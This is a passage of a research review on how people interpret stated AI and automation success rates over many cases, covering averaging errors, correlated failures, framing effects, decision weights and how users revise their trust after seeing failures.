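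Showing students their earlier estimates reduced the error. In the second experiment, 41 students again estimated the chances for single boxes and then for pairs, but about half of them could still see their single-box estimates when they judged the pairs. These students overestimated the chances for pairs by 8 points on average, compared with 20 for the others. Averaging fitted the estimates of 18 of the 21 students without this aid better than multiplication did, but only 10 of the 20 with it. The students with the aid also differed greatly from one another. By the last round, 8 of them almost never rated a pair as more likely than one of its boxes, while 6 did so nearly every time.

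Someone reading an AI forecast is closer to the aided students, because the 95% is on the screen. Many users will probably multiply, or at least realise that the chance of a perfect run must be lower than 95%. Others will probably still average, and their error grows with the number of cases. An answer of 95% is 5 points too high over two cases and 59 points too high over 20.

Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025), in *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, found an exception to averaging that matters for reliable systems. Participants saw a jar of 90 blue and 10 yellow balls and estimated the chance of drawing particular sequences of three, with each ball returned before the next draw. They overestimated every sequence containing a yellow ball, but not three blues in a row. The true chance of three blues is 73%, and averaging the chances of the individual draws would give 90%, so averaging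 does not describe these answers well.

Another explanation is that people avoid extreme estimates. This would raise their answers for unlikely sequences and lower them for likely ones, as in the marble predictions. In the first of two studies, participants judged two blues followed by a yellow to be only about 15 percentage points less likely than three blues, although the true gap is 65 points. Some may have misunderstood the question and counted other orders of the same colours, but even then the gap should have been 49 points.

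For an AI aid with 20 cases, both explanations imply that people will overestimate the 36% chance of a perfect run, but by different amounts. Averaging gives 95%, whereas a pull towards the middle gives something between 36% and 50%. A user who answers 45% has roughly the right idea, but one who answers 95% may leave the aid unsupervised on linked steps. Neither experiment can show which answer is more common, because Nilsson and colleagues used two draws and Abel and colleagues used three.

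### The same error as a risk of failure

People who overestimate the chance that every case succeeds will, if their answers are consistent, underestimate the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. The table shows both forms of the averaging error for an aid with a 95% chance of success on each independent case.

| Cases | No failures: correct | No failures: averaging | At least one failure: correct | At least one failure: averaging |
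|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 64% | 5% |

In relative terms, the error looks much worse when stated as a risk of failure. Over 20 cases, the averager's estimate of the chance of a perfect run is between two and three times too high, but the estimate of the risk of at least one failure is about 13 times too low.

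*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) examines how people estimate a cumulative risk, the chance of making at least one error in a spreadsheet. Thirty-five business students each built a two-year income statement from a written description and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% of them had made one. Students working in groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of their spreadsheets had errors. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone whether they thought they were among the few with no errors, well over half raised their hands.

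A spreadsheet resembles a long run of cases, because one bad formula can spoil the result. Panko cites laboratory studies that found uncorrected errors in at least 1% of formula cells. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that with a 99% chance of success per step, the chance of an entirely correct run falls below half at 69 steps. The students may have failed to see how small risks build up, or they may have thought they hardly ever get a formula wrong. Panko did not ask about single formulas, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. People may also judge their own work more kindly than a machine's, in which case they would misjudge AI forecasts by less.

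In a second experiment, Panko told some students beforehand what share of earlier students had got the same task wrong. This modestly reduced overconfidence and errors. An AI supplier could similarly state the 64% risk of at least one failure in a batch of 20, so that users would not have to calculate it from the 95% success rate. The modest effect suggests that some users would still think their own batch was safer than average.

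People's answers to two forms of the same question don't always match. AI Impacts (2017), a research project on the future of AI, describes modest evidence of this from surveys of AI experts and online workers. Some respondents gave the probability that an AI milestone would arrive by a certain year, and others gave the year by which it would reach a certain probability. The first group's forecasts were later. There could be a similar gap between people's answers when they are asked how likely a failure is within 20 cases (64%) and when they are asked how many cases it takes for a failure to become more likely than not (14).

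Adding the risks leads to the opposite error, overestimating the chance of at least one failure. Twenty risks of 5% add up to 100%, which means that one failure is expected on average, not that a failure is certain. Adding is a good approximation when the total is small. For two 5% risks it gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.75%.

### When multiplication is wrong too

Multiplication gives the correct answer in those experiments because marbles from separate boxes are independent. It may give the wrong answer for an AI system, because the system's failures can cluster. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, which is correct if the steps are independent. But the chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if exactly one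 always succeeds. The 50% forecast for each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

For 20 cases at 95% accuracy, the chance of a perfect batch has an even wider possible range, from zero to 95%. It is zero if the aid makes exactly one mistake in every batch, on a random case. It is 95%, as the averager answered, if failures always come together, so that the aid gets either all 20 cases right or all 20 wrong. The faulty-update example, with its 56% chance of a perfect batch, lies between independent failures and failures that always come together.

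Failures may also cluster within a single task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on the older model GPT-4. Its edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. One error may make the next more likely, or hard tasks may produce several errors each. Either way, as with the faulty update, a user who guesses 50% where multiplication gives 36% might be closer to the truth, perhaps by luck. If researchers want 36% to be the only correct answer, they have to tell participants that the cases are independent.

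The calculation also changes when agents check their own work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the success rate per step after checking as p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr, where p is the rate before checking. The check catches a share c of the errors, and the agent repairs a share r of those. The check also wrongly flags a share f of the correct steps, and the agent spoils a share b of those while trying to fix them.

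Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right before checking its work. It then catches 80% of its errors and repairs 75% of those, but it also wrongly flags 2% of its correct steps and spoils half of those. Checking raises its success rate per step to about 97%, and its chance of completing 20 independent steps from 36% to 55%. If false alarms spoil more steps than the repairs rescue, checking makes the agent less reliable. A user therefore needs to know whether the 95% was measured before or after checking. In this example it was measured before, so multiplying it across the 20 steps would underestimate the agent's chance of success.

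### Listing the ways to fail

A supplier might also break the 5% risk of failure on each case into its causes, such as misread numbers and missing pages. This can make the total risk seem smaller. In 2023 the psychologists Karmarkar and Kupor named this the unlikelihood effect. In one of their experiments, all participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of a flea bite that causes an infection. Some read that the whole 58% came from one kind of flea, while others read a list of seven kinds with chances of around 8% each. Those who read the list judged the infection less likely.

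*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) re-analyses the original experiments and reports six more. In most of the original experiments, a minority who gave very low answers caused much of the effect, while most people answered close to the correct total. When asked to explain their answers, some participants described averaging the seven percentages instead of adding them. Those whose explanations mentioned the 58% showed no effect. The effect disappeared in a later experiment, where participants first solved a similar problem that made them add up the percentages for each make of car to find the share of a town's residents who own one.

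Bad arithmetic probably explains only part of the effect. The effect was especially strong when participants read 21 ways in which a vitamin deficiency could harm the immune system, with percentages that added up to 96%, and weren't told the total. A pie chart weakened the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, with only two causes (46% and 40%), a practice problem reduced the effect by about half.

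Nobody seems to have tested the effect on forecasts of AI failure. The totals in Ingendahl and colleagues' experiments ranged from 58% to 96%, far above a failure risk of, say, 5%. A risk that small can fall by at most five percentage points, so the effect might hardly show on a scale from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". It could still matter over many cases. Suppose an aid has four separate causes of failure, with chances of 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5% per case, and no case can fail in more than one way. A user who averages these chances gets a failure rate of 1.25% instead of 5%. Even if the user then multiplies correctly over 20 independent cases, they will put the chance of no failures at 78% instead of 36%.

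A list of causes without percentages could have the opposite effect. According to support theory, which Ingendahl and colleagues discuss, listing the ways something can happen generally makes it seem more likely. A supplier who lists "misread numbers, missing pages, wrong currency" without percentages might therefore make users expect more failures than one who only warns that the aid can make mistakes.

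## Rating how reliable the system is

A user who correctly expects a system to succeed 19 times in 20 still has to choose a standard for judging whether that makes it reliable. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a study of people working with an AI's advice, researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and asked whether that was low, average or high for an AI doing the task, and whether the average person could do better. The answers probably depend on each other, since 80% is less impressive if people can manage 99% than if they manage 50%.

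Some people judge reliability against a cut-off. In a study of household robots, one participant said that an estimated success rate below 70% felt "iffy", and four others mentioned thresholds. Three people who watched a robot in person wanted it to be roughly as capable as a human. Others asked what a failure might damage, so the success rate people require can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, someone might accept 80% for moving a banana but not for carrying a vase.

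A user may also apply the cut-off to a whole batch instead of each case. The AI aid in the 20-case example has well over a 70% chance of getting each case right, but it would need a success rate of about 98.2% per case to have a 70% chance of getting all 20 right. A low rating therefore doesn't show that someone misread the forecast.

### Success rates for household robots

Most studies ask people to rate a system after they have watched it work, when the results have already influenced them. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues also asked for ratings beforehand, in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed attention checks. The rest considered 16 household tasks, such as stacking cups or closing an oven door, taken from published tests of robots. The robots' real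 success rates ranged from 20% to 100% and averaged 66%. Eleven of the 16 rates were based on only five attempts each.

For each task, participants saw a picture of the robot and up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimate of its success rate, a likely way it would fail, its past success rate on a similar task, and a way it had failed at that similar task. Every participant saw all 16 combinations, from none to all four, each with a different task. The "estimates" were really the robot's test results on the task, so they were as accurate as the tests.

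Participants then rated several statements from 1 to 5, including whether they had enough information to assess the robot, would feel comfortable with it doing the task at home, and would trust it to do the task on its own. Afterwards they watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to the robot's real success rate, and again rated whether the information had been enough.

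| Information shown | Sense of having enough information | Comfort and trust | Share who found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimated success rate | Clear increase | Higher when the rate was high | 79% |
| Robot's likely way of failing | Smaller increase | No increase | 63% |
| Past success rate on a similar task | Clear increase | Higher when the rate was high | 84% |
| Past failure on a similar task | Smaller increase | No increase | 71% |

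The success rates explained about 26% of the variation in participants' comfort and trust, while the amount of information explained only about 1%. Descriptions of failures made people feel better informed but not more comfortable. This is reasonable, since learning that a robot may drop a pan lid is useful but not reassuring.

In written comments, 31 people preferred success rates from real data and 30 preferred the robot's estimates. Nineteen said the value of the real data depended on how similar the tasks were. They had good reason for caution, because one robot put a can of soup in the refrigerator in four of five attempts but put away a bottle of tea, a supposedly similar task, in only one of five.

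Sheidlower and colleagues conclude that people without expertise generally read success rates as experts intend, because higher rates led to more trust and confidence. The evidence that people could predict what the robot would do is weaker. When the estimated success rate was on the screen, participants' answers matched the outcome 61.9% of the time. Always predicting success on these 16 tasks would be right about 66% of the time, and predicting success whenever the rate was above 50% would be right about 76% of the time. But the researchers inferred participants' predictions from a confidence rating instead of asking for a yes-or-no prediction. They counted agreement with "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task" as a prediction of success and any other answer, including a neutral one, as a prediction of failure. A cautious person who chose "neutral" for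 a robot with an 80% success rate would usually have been marked wrong.

The study also gives weak evidence of overconfidence. When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged about 76%. That is not very low for this set of tasks, since seven of the 16 had a rate of exactly 80% and only one had a higher rate. Even if someone had given the top rating only to those eight tasks, the average would have been about 83%. Strongly agreeing on a five-point scale that the robot will succeed is also not a claim that success is certain.

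A smaller study tested whether people want different information when the robot is in front of them. Fourteen people in a university lobby watched a robot arm repeatedly try to put soup cans on a shelf, and then judged the same four kinds of information. Most found all four useful. There was no significant difference between the four, though 14 people are too few to reveal a modest difference. Some of their concerns were more concrete than those of the online participants, such as one person's worry about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor.

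### Decision weights

Kamada and Yuizono found a less reassuring pattern in two experiments on stated AI accuracy, with 91 and 20 participants. People undervalued high accuracy and overvalued low accuracy. Prospect theory, a theory of how people choose between risky options, describes the same pattern in choices between gambles. According to the theory, people choose as if they had replaced each probability p with a decision weight w(p). In 1992 its creators, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, proposed this formula for the weight:

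w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ sets how much the weight differs from the probability. If γ is 1, they are equal. For gambles over gains, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61. For a 95% chance, 0.95 and 0.05 raised to the power 0.61 are about 0.969 and 0.161. Their sum is 1.130, which raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.222. The weight is 0.969 divided by 1.222, or about 0.79.

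| Probability | Decision weight (γ = 0.61) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 36% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.79 |
| 99% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The curve is steepest near the ends. Going from 95% to certainty adds 0.21 to the weight, slightly more than going from 50% to 80%. If people treat AI accuracy in the same way, they probably care a great deal about removing the last few failures. The curve hardly distorts the 36% chance of a perfect batch, so a user's reaction could also depend on which of the two correct figures the supplier states.

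Someone can give a 95% chance a decision weight of 0.79 and still correctly expect 95 successes in 100. Suppose they have a ticket with a 95% chance of winning $100, and each extra dollar is worth the same to them. They would sell the ticket for about $79, perhaps because they dislike the thought of ending up with nothing when they could have had a sure payment. The weights in the table for 95% and 5% also sum to 0.92, whereas the two probabilities must sum to 1.

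Kamada and Yuizono's result is therefore evidence of how people value accuracy, but not necessarily of how often they expect the AI to fail. Someone who undervalues a 95% accurate AI may expect more than one failure in 20 cases, or may expect exactly one and strongly dislike it. A clearer explanation of the percentage could help correct a false expectation, but it would not change the dislike. If designers adjusted the displayed percentage to cancel the distortion, they would give a false forecast to someone who already expects 19 successes.

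A simpler explanation is that participants may have kept their answers away from the ends of the scale, like the students who predicted marble draws for Nilsson and colleagues. People who do this will seem to undervalue high accuracy and overvalue low accuracy, whatever they would choose in a gamble. Asking participants to rate an AI with a stated accuracy of 50% would help separate the two explanations. A pull towards the middle of the scale would leave the rating near the midpoint, whereas the formula gives 50% a weight of only 0.42.

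### Positive and negative wording

"A 95% chance of success" and "a 5% chance of failure" are the same forecast, but people might rate them differently. Research on framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different ways, suggests that people often react more strongly when those facts are described as losses. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated self-driving car. They described the same reliability positively or negatively to 30 people, nearly all of them students.

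Each participant went on 16 drives through fog. At an intersection, the car reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or driving on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. The car was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the participant's group. Before each drive, participants read a sentence about the car's reliability. The 75% group read that it had either "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or "a relatively low chance of driving task failure".

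The wording had no significant effect on trust, perceived reliability or willingness to follow the car's suggestions. Trust averaged 3.56 out of 5 after negative descriptions and 3.47 after positive ones, a small difference in the opposite direction from what framing research would predict. The car's actual reliability mattered much more. Trust averaged 4.05 in the 100% group, 3.40 in the 75% group and 3.09 in the 50% group.

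This is weak evidence about how people would respond to a numerical forecast. Participants gave their ratings after seeing how each drive went. The descriptions contained no percentages, and one participant wanted to know exactly what the adverbs meant. Several noticed no difference between the two wordings, and one said they had stopped taking in the messages by the last few drives. Li and colleagues also analysed the 480 trust ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes a small effect of wording harder to detect.

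Whether a percentage describes successes or failures could matter more when people compare systems. If one aid succeeds in 95% of cases and another in 97.5%, the second sounds only slightly better. When the same aids are described as failing in 5% and 2.5% of cases, the second sounds twice as good. The driving study did not include such comparisons because each participant experienced only one level of reliability.

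### Numeracy and analogies

People might also misjudge a stated accuracy because they find percentages hard to interpret. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. Participants made each decision alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. Another was also told that the AI was 75% accurate. A third was told both this figure and that the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

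Neither the percentage nor the analogies changed how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Trust ratings did not differ significantly either. The final decision was right 54% of the time among people who saw only the AI's advice, 55% among those who also saw its accuracy percentage, and 48% among those given an analogy. The AI was right in seven of the ten cases, so all three groups would have done better by always following it.

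Participants' ease with numbers made no clear difference to how often they agreed with the AI. The quarter who rated their own number skills lowest agreed with it in 71% of their final decisions, compared with 69% for everyone else. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people ignored the AI because they could not understand "75%", because He and colleagues relied on self-ratings and did not test whether anyone understood the figure.

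Participants who were familiar with the subject of an analogy found the analogy more useful and felt that they understood the system better. But people can also transfer their opinions of that subject to the AI. One participant usually distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the AI too. Of the 57 people who commented negatively on the analogies, 14 said that the percentage was enough on its own. In a second study, 248 people saw all three analogies. They knew much less about French trains than about vaccines or weather forecasts, but relied on the AI to about the same extent with each analogy.

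He et al. suspect that participants overestimated their own skill at judging loans. This is plausible because people who think they are right 80% of the time have little reason to follow an AI that is right 75% of the time. But the researchers did not ask participants how well they thought they were doing, so the explanation rests mainly on other research about overconfidence.

Analogies had more mixed results in earlier studies of medical risks, which He and colleagues review. In one study, people rated a risk of 1 in 100 at 3.5 on a seven-point scale and a risk of 1 in 900 at 3.1. Comparing the risks to drawing a red ball from a jar lowered both ratings by one point, so people felt safer but were no better at telling the two risks apart. In another study, analogies helped people with good number skills to distinguish risks of 1 in 110, 1 in 770 and 1 in 5,390, but did not help people with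 poor ones. In a third, people with poor number skills could tell risks apart on a visual scale once it also showed the equivalent number of cigarettes smoked per day.

In the medical ratings, a ninefold difference in risk moved the average by only 0.4 points. An AI aid that failed in 1 of every 100 cases would have an 82% chance of getting through 20 independent cases without a mistake. At a ninth of that rate, 1 in 900, the chance would be 98%.

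### Why the results differ

The robot study suggests that people respond sensibly to success rates, while Kamada and Yuizono's experiments suggest that people distort them. Both can be true because the robot study mainly shows that people rank the rates correctly, and the prospect-theory formula preserves that ranking. Someone who gives a 20% chance a weight of 0.26 and an 80% chance a weight of 0.61 will still trust the 80% robot more. To detect the distortion, researchers would have to measure how much more people trust that robot and compare the difference with a standard such as the expected number of successes.

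Stated accuracy affected ratings in the robot study but not in the loan study, which is harder to explain. One likely reason is that participants in the robot study saw many different rates, so they could tell that 80% was good for these robots and 20% was bad. Participants in the loan study saw only one figure, 75%, and had only an analogy to compare it to. Relying on the loan AI also often meant that participants had to overrule a decision they had just made, while those in the robot study had no answer of their own to give up. But that second difference can't be the whole explanation, because trust ratings in the loan study did not change either.

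A stated accuracy may also matter only when it differs from what people already assume. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell who was lying. People who relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing its quality did worse than they would have done alone, but they recovered once they learned how effective it was. A good adviser helped whether or not people knew its quality. Participants seem to have assumed that the AI was competent, so only learning that it was poor changed their results. If the loan participants already assumed that an AI would be right about three-quarters of the time, they learned nothing new from "75% accurate".

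An earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues, summarised by He and colleagues, fits this explanation. Participants predicted, with an AI's help, whether someone would want to see their date again. When they were told nothing about the AI's accuracy, their final answers agreed with it about 75% of the time. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, and 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%. This weak response could come from undervaluing high probabilities, but agreement rates alone can't rule out overconfidence in one's own judgment.

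Ratings of a forecast also matter most at high success rates, where these studies tested them least. The robot study had no task with a success rate between 80% and 100%, the loan study used only 75%, and the driving study tested 75% and 100% but nothing in between. Someone might give the same top rating to aids with success rates of 95% and 99% because both sound excellent, but the second is more than twice as likely to handle 20 independent cases without a mistake.

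## Revising the estimate as results come in

Once users start working with an AI aid, they can compare its results with the supplier's forecast. Suppose the supplier forecasts a 95% chance of success on each case, and the aid gets two of a user's first five cases wrong. The user could keep believing 95%, switch to the 60% they have just seen, or settle somewhere in between. The right estimate depends on how much evidence supports the forecast and on whether the aid may have changed.

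### Combining the forecast with new results

Suppose the 95% forecast carries the same weight as 40 past cases, 38 successes and 2 failures. Adding the five new cases gives 41 successes in 45, or about 91%. In general, if a forecast p carries the weight of S past cases and the user then sees c successes and f failures, the revised estimate is (S × p + c) / (S + c + f). The formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

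| Past cases behind the 95% | Estimate after 2 failures in 5 | Expected successes in the next 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 16.7 |
| 40 | 91% | 18.2 |
| 400 | 95% | 18.9 |

A supplier who states only "95%" leaves the user unable to tell which row applies.

If a forecast of 95% success is based on 40 cases, a single failure lowers the estimate to 92.7%, while a single success raises it only to 95.1%. The failure changes the estimate 19 times as much, so reacting much more strongly to failures than to successes is not a bias in itself. If the forecast is right, successes are also 19 times as common, so the changes cancel out on average.

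New results change the chance of a perfect run more than they change the estimate for one case. The earlier figure of 36% for 20 cases assumed a success rate of exactly 95%. If that rate comes from only 40 cases, the true rate may be higher or lower, and this uncertainty raises the chance to about 43%, as it did in the faulty-update example. After the two failures in five cases, the chance falls to about 21%.

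All of this assumes that the aid hasn't changed and that the user's cases resemble the supplier's. An aid that is right 95% of the time would fail at least twice in five cases only about 2% of the time, so the user might wonder whether something has changed. Suppose they had thought there was a 5% chance that a recent update had cut the success rate to 60%. Two failures in five are about 16 times as likely at 60% as at 95%, so the chance of a faulty update rises to about 46%, and the estimated chance that the aid gets the next case right falls to 79%. If they had put the chance of a faulty update at 1%, that estimate would fall only to 90%. Someone who lowers their estimate to 80% after two failures may be overreacting, or may have had good reason to suspect the update.

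### How far people move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju tracked how people revised their estimates after each result in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). They had 240 American adults use a simulated assistant for three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants saw no forecast. In each of ten rounds per task, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, learned the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

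The researchers compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule would give from the participant's own starting belief. To measure how firmly participants held that belief, the researchers asked them before each task what they would believe if the AI gave one correct answer, and what they would believe if it gave one wrong answer. For example, someone who starts at 70% and would drop to 60% after one failure is giving the 70% the same weight as six past cases. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as their earlier answers implied.

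Suppose a user gives a forecast of 95% success as much weight as 40 observed cases, then sees the AI system fail in two of five cases. The estimate should fall to about 91%. A user who revises it only half as far, to 93%, would expect 18.6 successes in the next 20 cases instead of 18.2, which hardly matters. Slow revision matters more when the forecast rests on little evidence or the system has become much worse.

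The average also combines two different kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that 67% of the reports did not change after a result. The reports that did change moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required. An average estimate of 93% could therefore mean that everyone moved from 95% to 93%, or that half the people stayed at 95% and the other half made the full update to 91%.

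Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report may hide a small change of mind, and that selecting the reports that moved can't reveal how people learn. For example, someone whose belief falls by three points after each failure, but who reports only in multiples of ten, will show no change for a while and then a jump that is too large for the latest result. The reports that moved therefore don't show that people revise almost perfectly whenever they revise at all. For a reliable aid, an unchanged report is often correct. After a success, the 40-case forecast should rise by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small a change for people to report.

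However, some of the unchanged reports did reflect a failure to learn. Participants who never changed their answer within any task and those who did both began about 30 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy, on average. The first group finished just as far away, while the second finished 21 points away. Both groups saw equally surprising results, so they had as much reason to revise their estimates.

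Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant who finished one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants were using what looked like a single assistant and could not have known that its performance on grammar didn't predict its performance on travel planning. A separate forecast for each task would give users a better starting estimate.

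### Different kinds of failure

People may not weigh every failure equally, as the formula does. In the betting experiment in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin flip, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

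| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.4 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.5 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.7 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.7 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.2 |

With about 30 people for each failure, the evidence that these reactions differ is weak. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for running several tests. The thermos result is also hard to interpret, because 42% of the people who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded.

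There are good reasons to treat the failures differently. A robot that can't close its gripper on a bottle will probably fail again, while one that throws away a stapler instead has shown that it can lift and drop things. But participants were betting on the same task with the same objects on the table, and a robot that confuses a stapler with a bottle could easily do it again. The experiment can't show who judged the risk best, because a person was secretly steering the arm and the later videos were all successes.

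Trust recovered quickly. After two more videos, both showing successes, 95% of participants favoured the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video had ended in failure still scored slightly lower than the rest, at 3.9 against 4.6. Bayes' rule gives a similar pattern for anyone who starts out unsure. If someone's initial belief is 50% and carries as much weight as two past cases, one failure lowers it to 33% and two successes then raise it to 60%, compared with 80% after three straight successes. Bayes' rule can therefore explain why someone unsure would switch from the robot to the coin and back again. But if someone starts with a 95% forecast that carries as much weight as 40 cases, one failure should not make them prefer the coin.

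Some participants saw the robot fail and then succeed within the first video, and their scores rose by about as much as those of people who saw only a success. The participants who saw both seem to have judged whether the bottle ended up in the trash and ignored the failed attempt. Ignoring a failure makes sense when the robot can easily try again, but not when the first attempt could break something.

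### Learning the rate from experience

People often underestimate an imperfect aid even after watching it for a long time, according to the research that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) review in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. One explanation is that people hold a "perfect automation" schema, the expectation that a machine should never make mistakes, so each error stands out and they lower their estimate too far.

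A large drop can follow logically from that expectation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that an aid is flawless and a 10% chance that it is right only 70% of the time. They expect it to be right in 97% of cases, but a single failure proves that it is not flawless, so their estimate falls to 70%. Their mistake was being so confident at the start that the aid was flawless. A forecast of 95% might help because users would then expect some failures from an aid that is working normally.

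A stated reliability figure seems to influence people even after they have gained experience. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse task in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. It was 75% reliable for everyone. Participants who had heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who had heard 90% were about right. In the last group, an inflated starting estimate may have offset a tendency to underrate the aid. In a simulated X-ray task by Pop and colleagues, people who expected automation to be reliable were more sensitive to changes in its performance.

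The pull towards the middle of the scale in Nilsson and colleagues' marble experiment would produce the same underestimate that the perfect-automation explanation predicts. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to estimate the reliability of an aid that is usually wrong. People who avoid extremes should overestimate it, while people who give each error too much weight should underestimate it.

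People can also learn to correct a forecast that is consistently too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's guess about which colour of dot was more common, along with its confidence in that guess. Participants judged whether the guess was right and immediately learned the answer. There were equal numbers of each colour, so only the AI's confidence could help them judge. The AI was right half the time, and for some groups the researchers shifted its confidence up or down.

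Over 50 rounds, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% when the AI's confidence was too high and from 62% to 88% when it was too low. Both groups ended up about as accurate as a group that saw unshifted confidence. Reversed confidence, where a high number meant that the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. Accuracy in that group rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of its members were still at or below 60% in the last 20 rounds.

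The conditions were favourable for learning because the AI failed often and its confidence nearly always separated right guesses from wrong ones. A user of a reliable aid sees far fewer mistakes to learn from. Over 500 cases, an aid that is right 95% of the time would make about 25 mistakes, and one that is right 93% of the time would make about 35. Chance could easily shift either number by five, so a user needs hundreds of cases to find out that an aid's accuracy is 93% and not the 95% its supplier claimed.

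### When reliability changes

The formula gives 91% whether the two failures come first or last among the five new cases. In many models of learning, the order changes the estimate. In the simplest kind, the estimate moves a fixed share of the way toward 100% after each success and toward 0% after each failure. With a share of 10%, a user who starts at 95% ends at 83% if the failures come first and 78% if they come last. Older results gradually count for less, which loses useful evidence if the aid never changes but helps the user keep up if it does.

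People do not always trust an automated aid more as it becomes more reliable. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in an image over 300 trials, with recommendations from an aid. In the group whose aid fell from 100% to 50% reliability, trust started high and then declined. Trust also declined in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. It increased only in a third group, whose aid improved from 70% to 100%.

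Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust has difficulty recovering after people have used a poor system. Averaging all past results could produce much the same pattern. If an aid's reliability rises steadily from 50% to 100%, it is right 75% of the time on average, compared with 85% if it rises from 70%. Someone who began by expecting 80% and counted all results equally would end up below 80% in the first case and above it in the second. In both cases they would underestimate the current aid, because the early failures came from a version that no longer exists. After a real repair, users have good reason to discard the old record, but they need to be told about the repair.

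Small, unannounced drops in an automated aid's reliability are hard to notice. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. Sixty people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 cases, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked each result and pressed a button when they first thought the aid had got worse.

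The researchers used these reports to estimate how large a loss had to be for half of the participants to report it within a given number of cases.

| Cases watched | Loss needed, starting at 75% | Loss needed, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

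The figures for 20 cases are extrapolations, since no participant faced a loss of more than 10 points. They still suggest that a user is unlikely to notice a modest decline within one batch of 20.

After 80 or more cases, participants needed a larger drop in reliability before they reported a decline in the aid that had started at 90% than in the one that had started at 75%. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who have come to expect high reliability dismiss early errors as chance. But participants were also much more likely to report a decline in the 75% aid when there was none. According to the fitted curves, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of doing so over 100 cases, compared with about 9% for the 90% aid. The lower threshold at 75% therefore doesn't mean that people were better at telling a real decline from bad luck.

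Participants may have done about as well as the evidence allowed. When the 90% aid dropped to 85%, a typical participant had about a 55% chance of reporting it within 100 cases. If failures fell at random, someone who knew the original rate exactly and reported a decline whenever they counted 15 or more failures in 100 cases would catch about 54% of such drops and raise a false alarm about 7% of the time. Paying closer attention would not help much, so users need more cases, a running tally or a warning from the supplier.

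### Failures on easy cases

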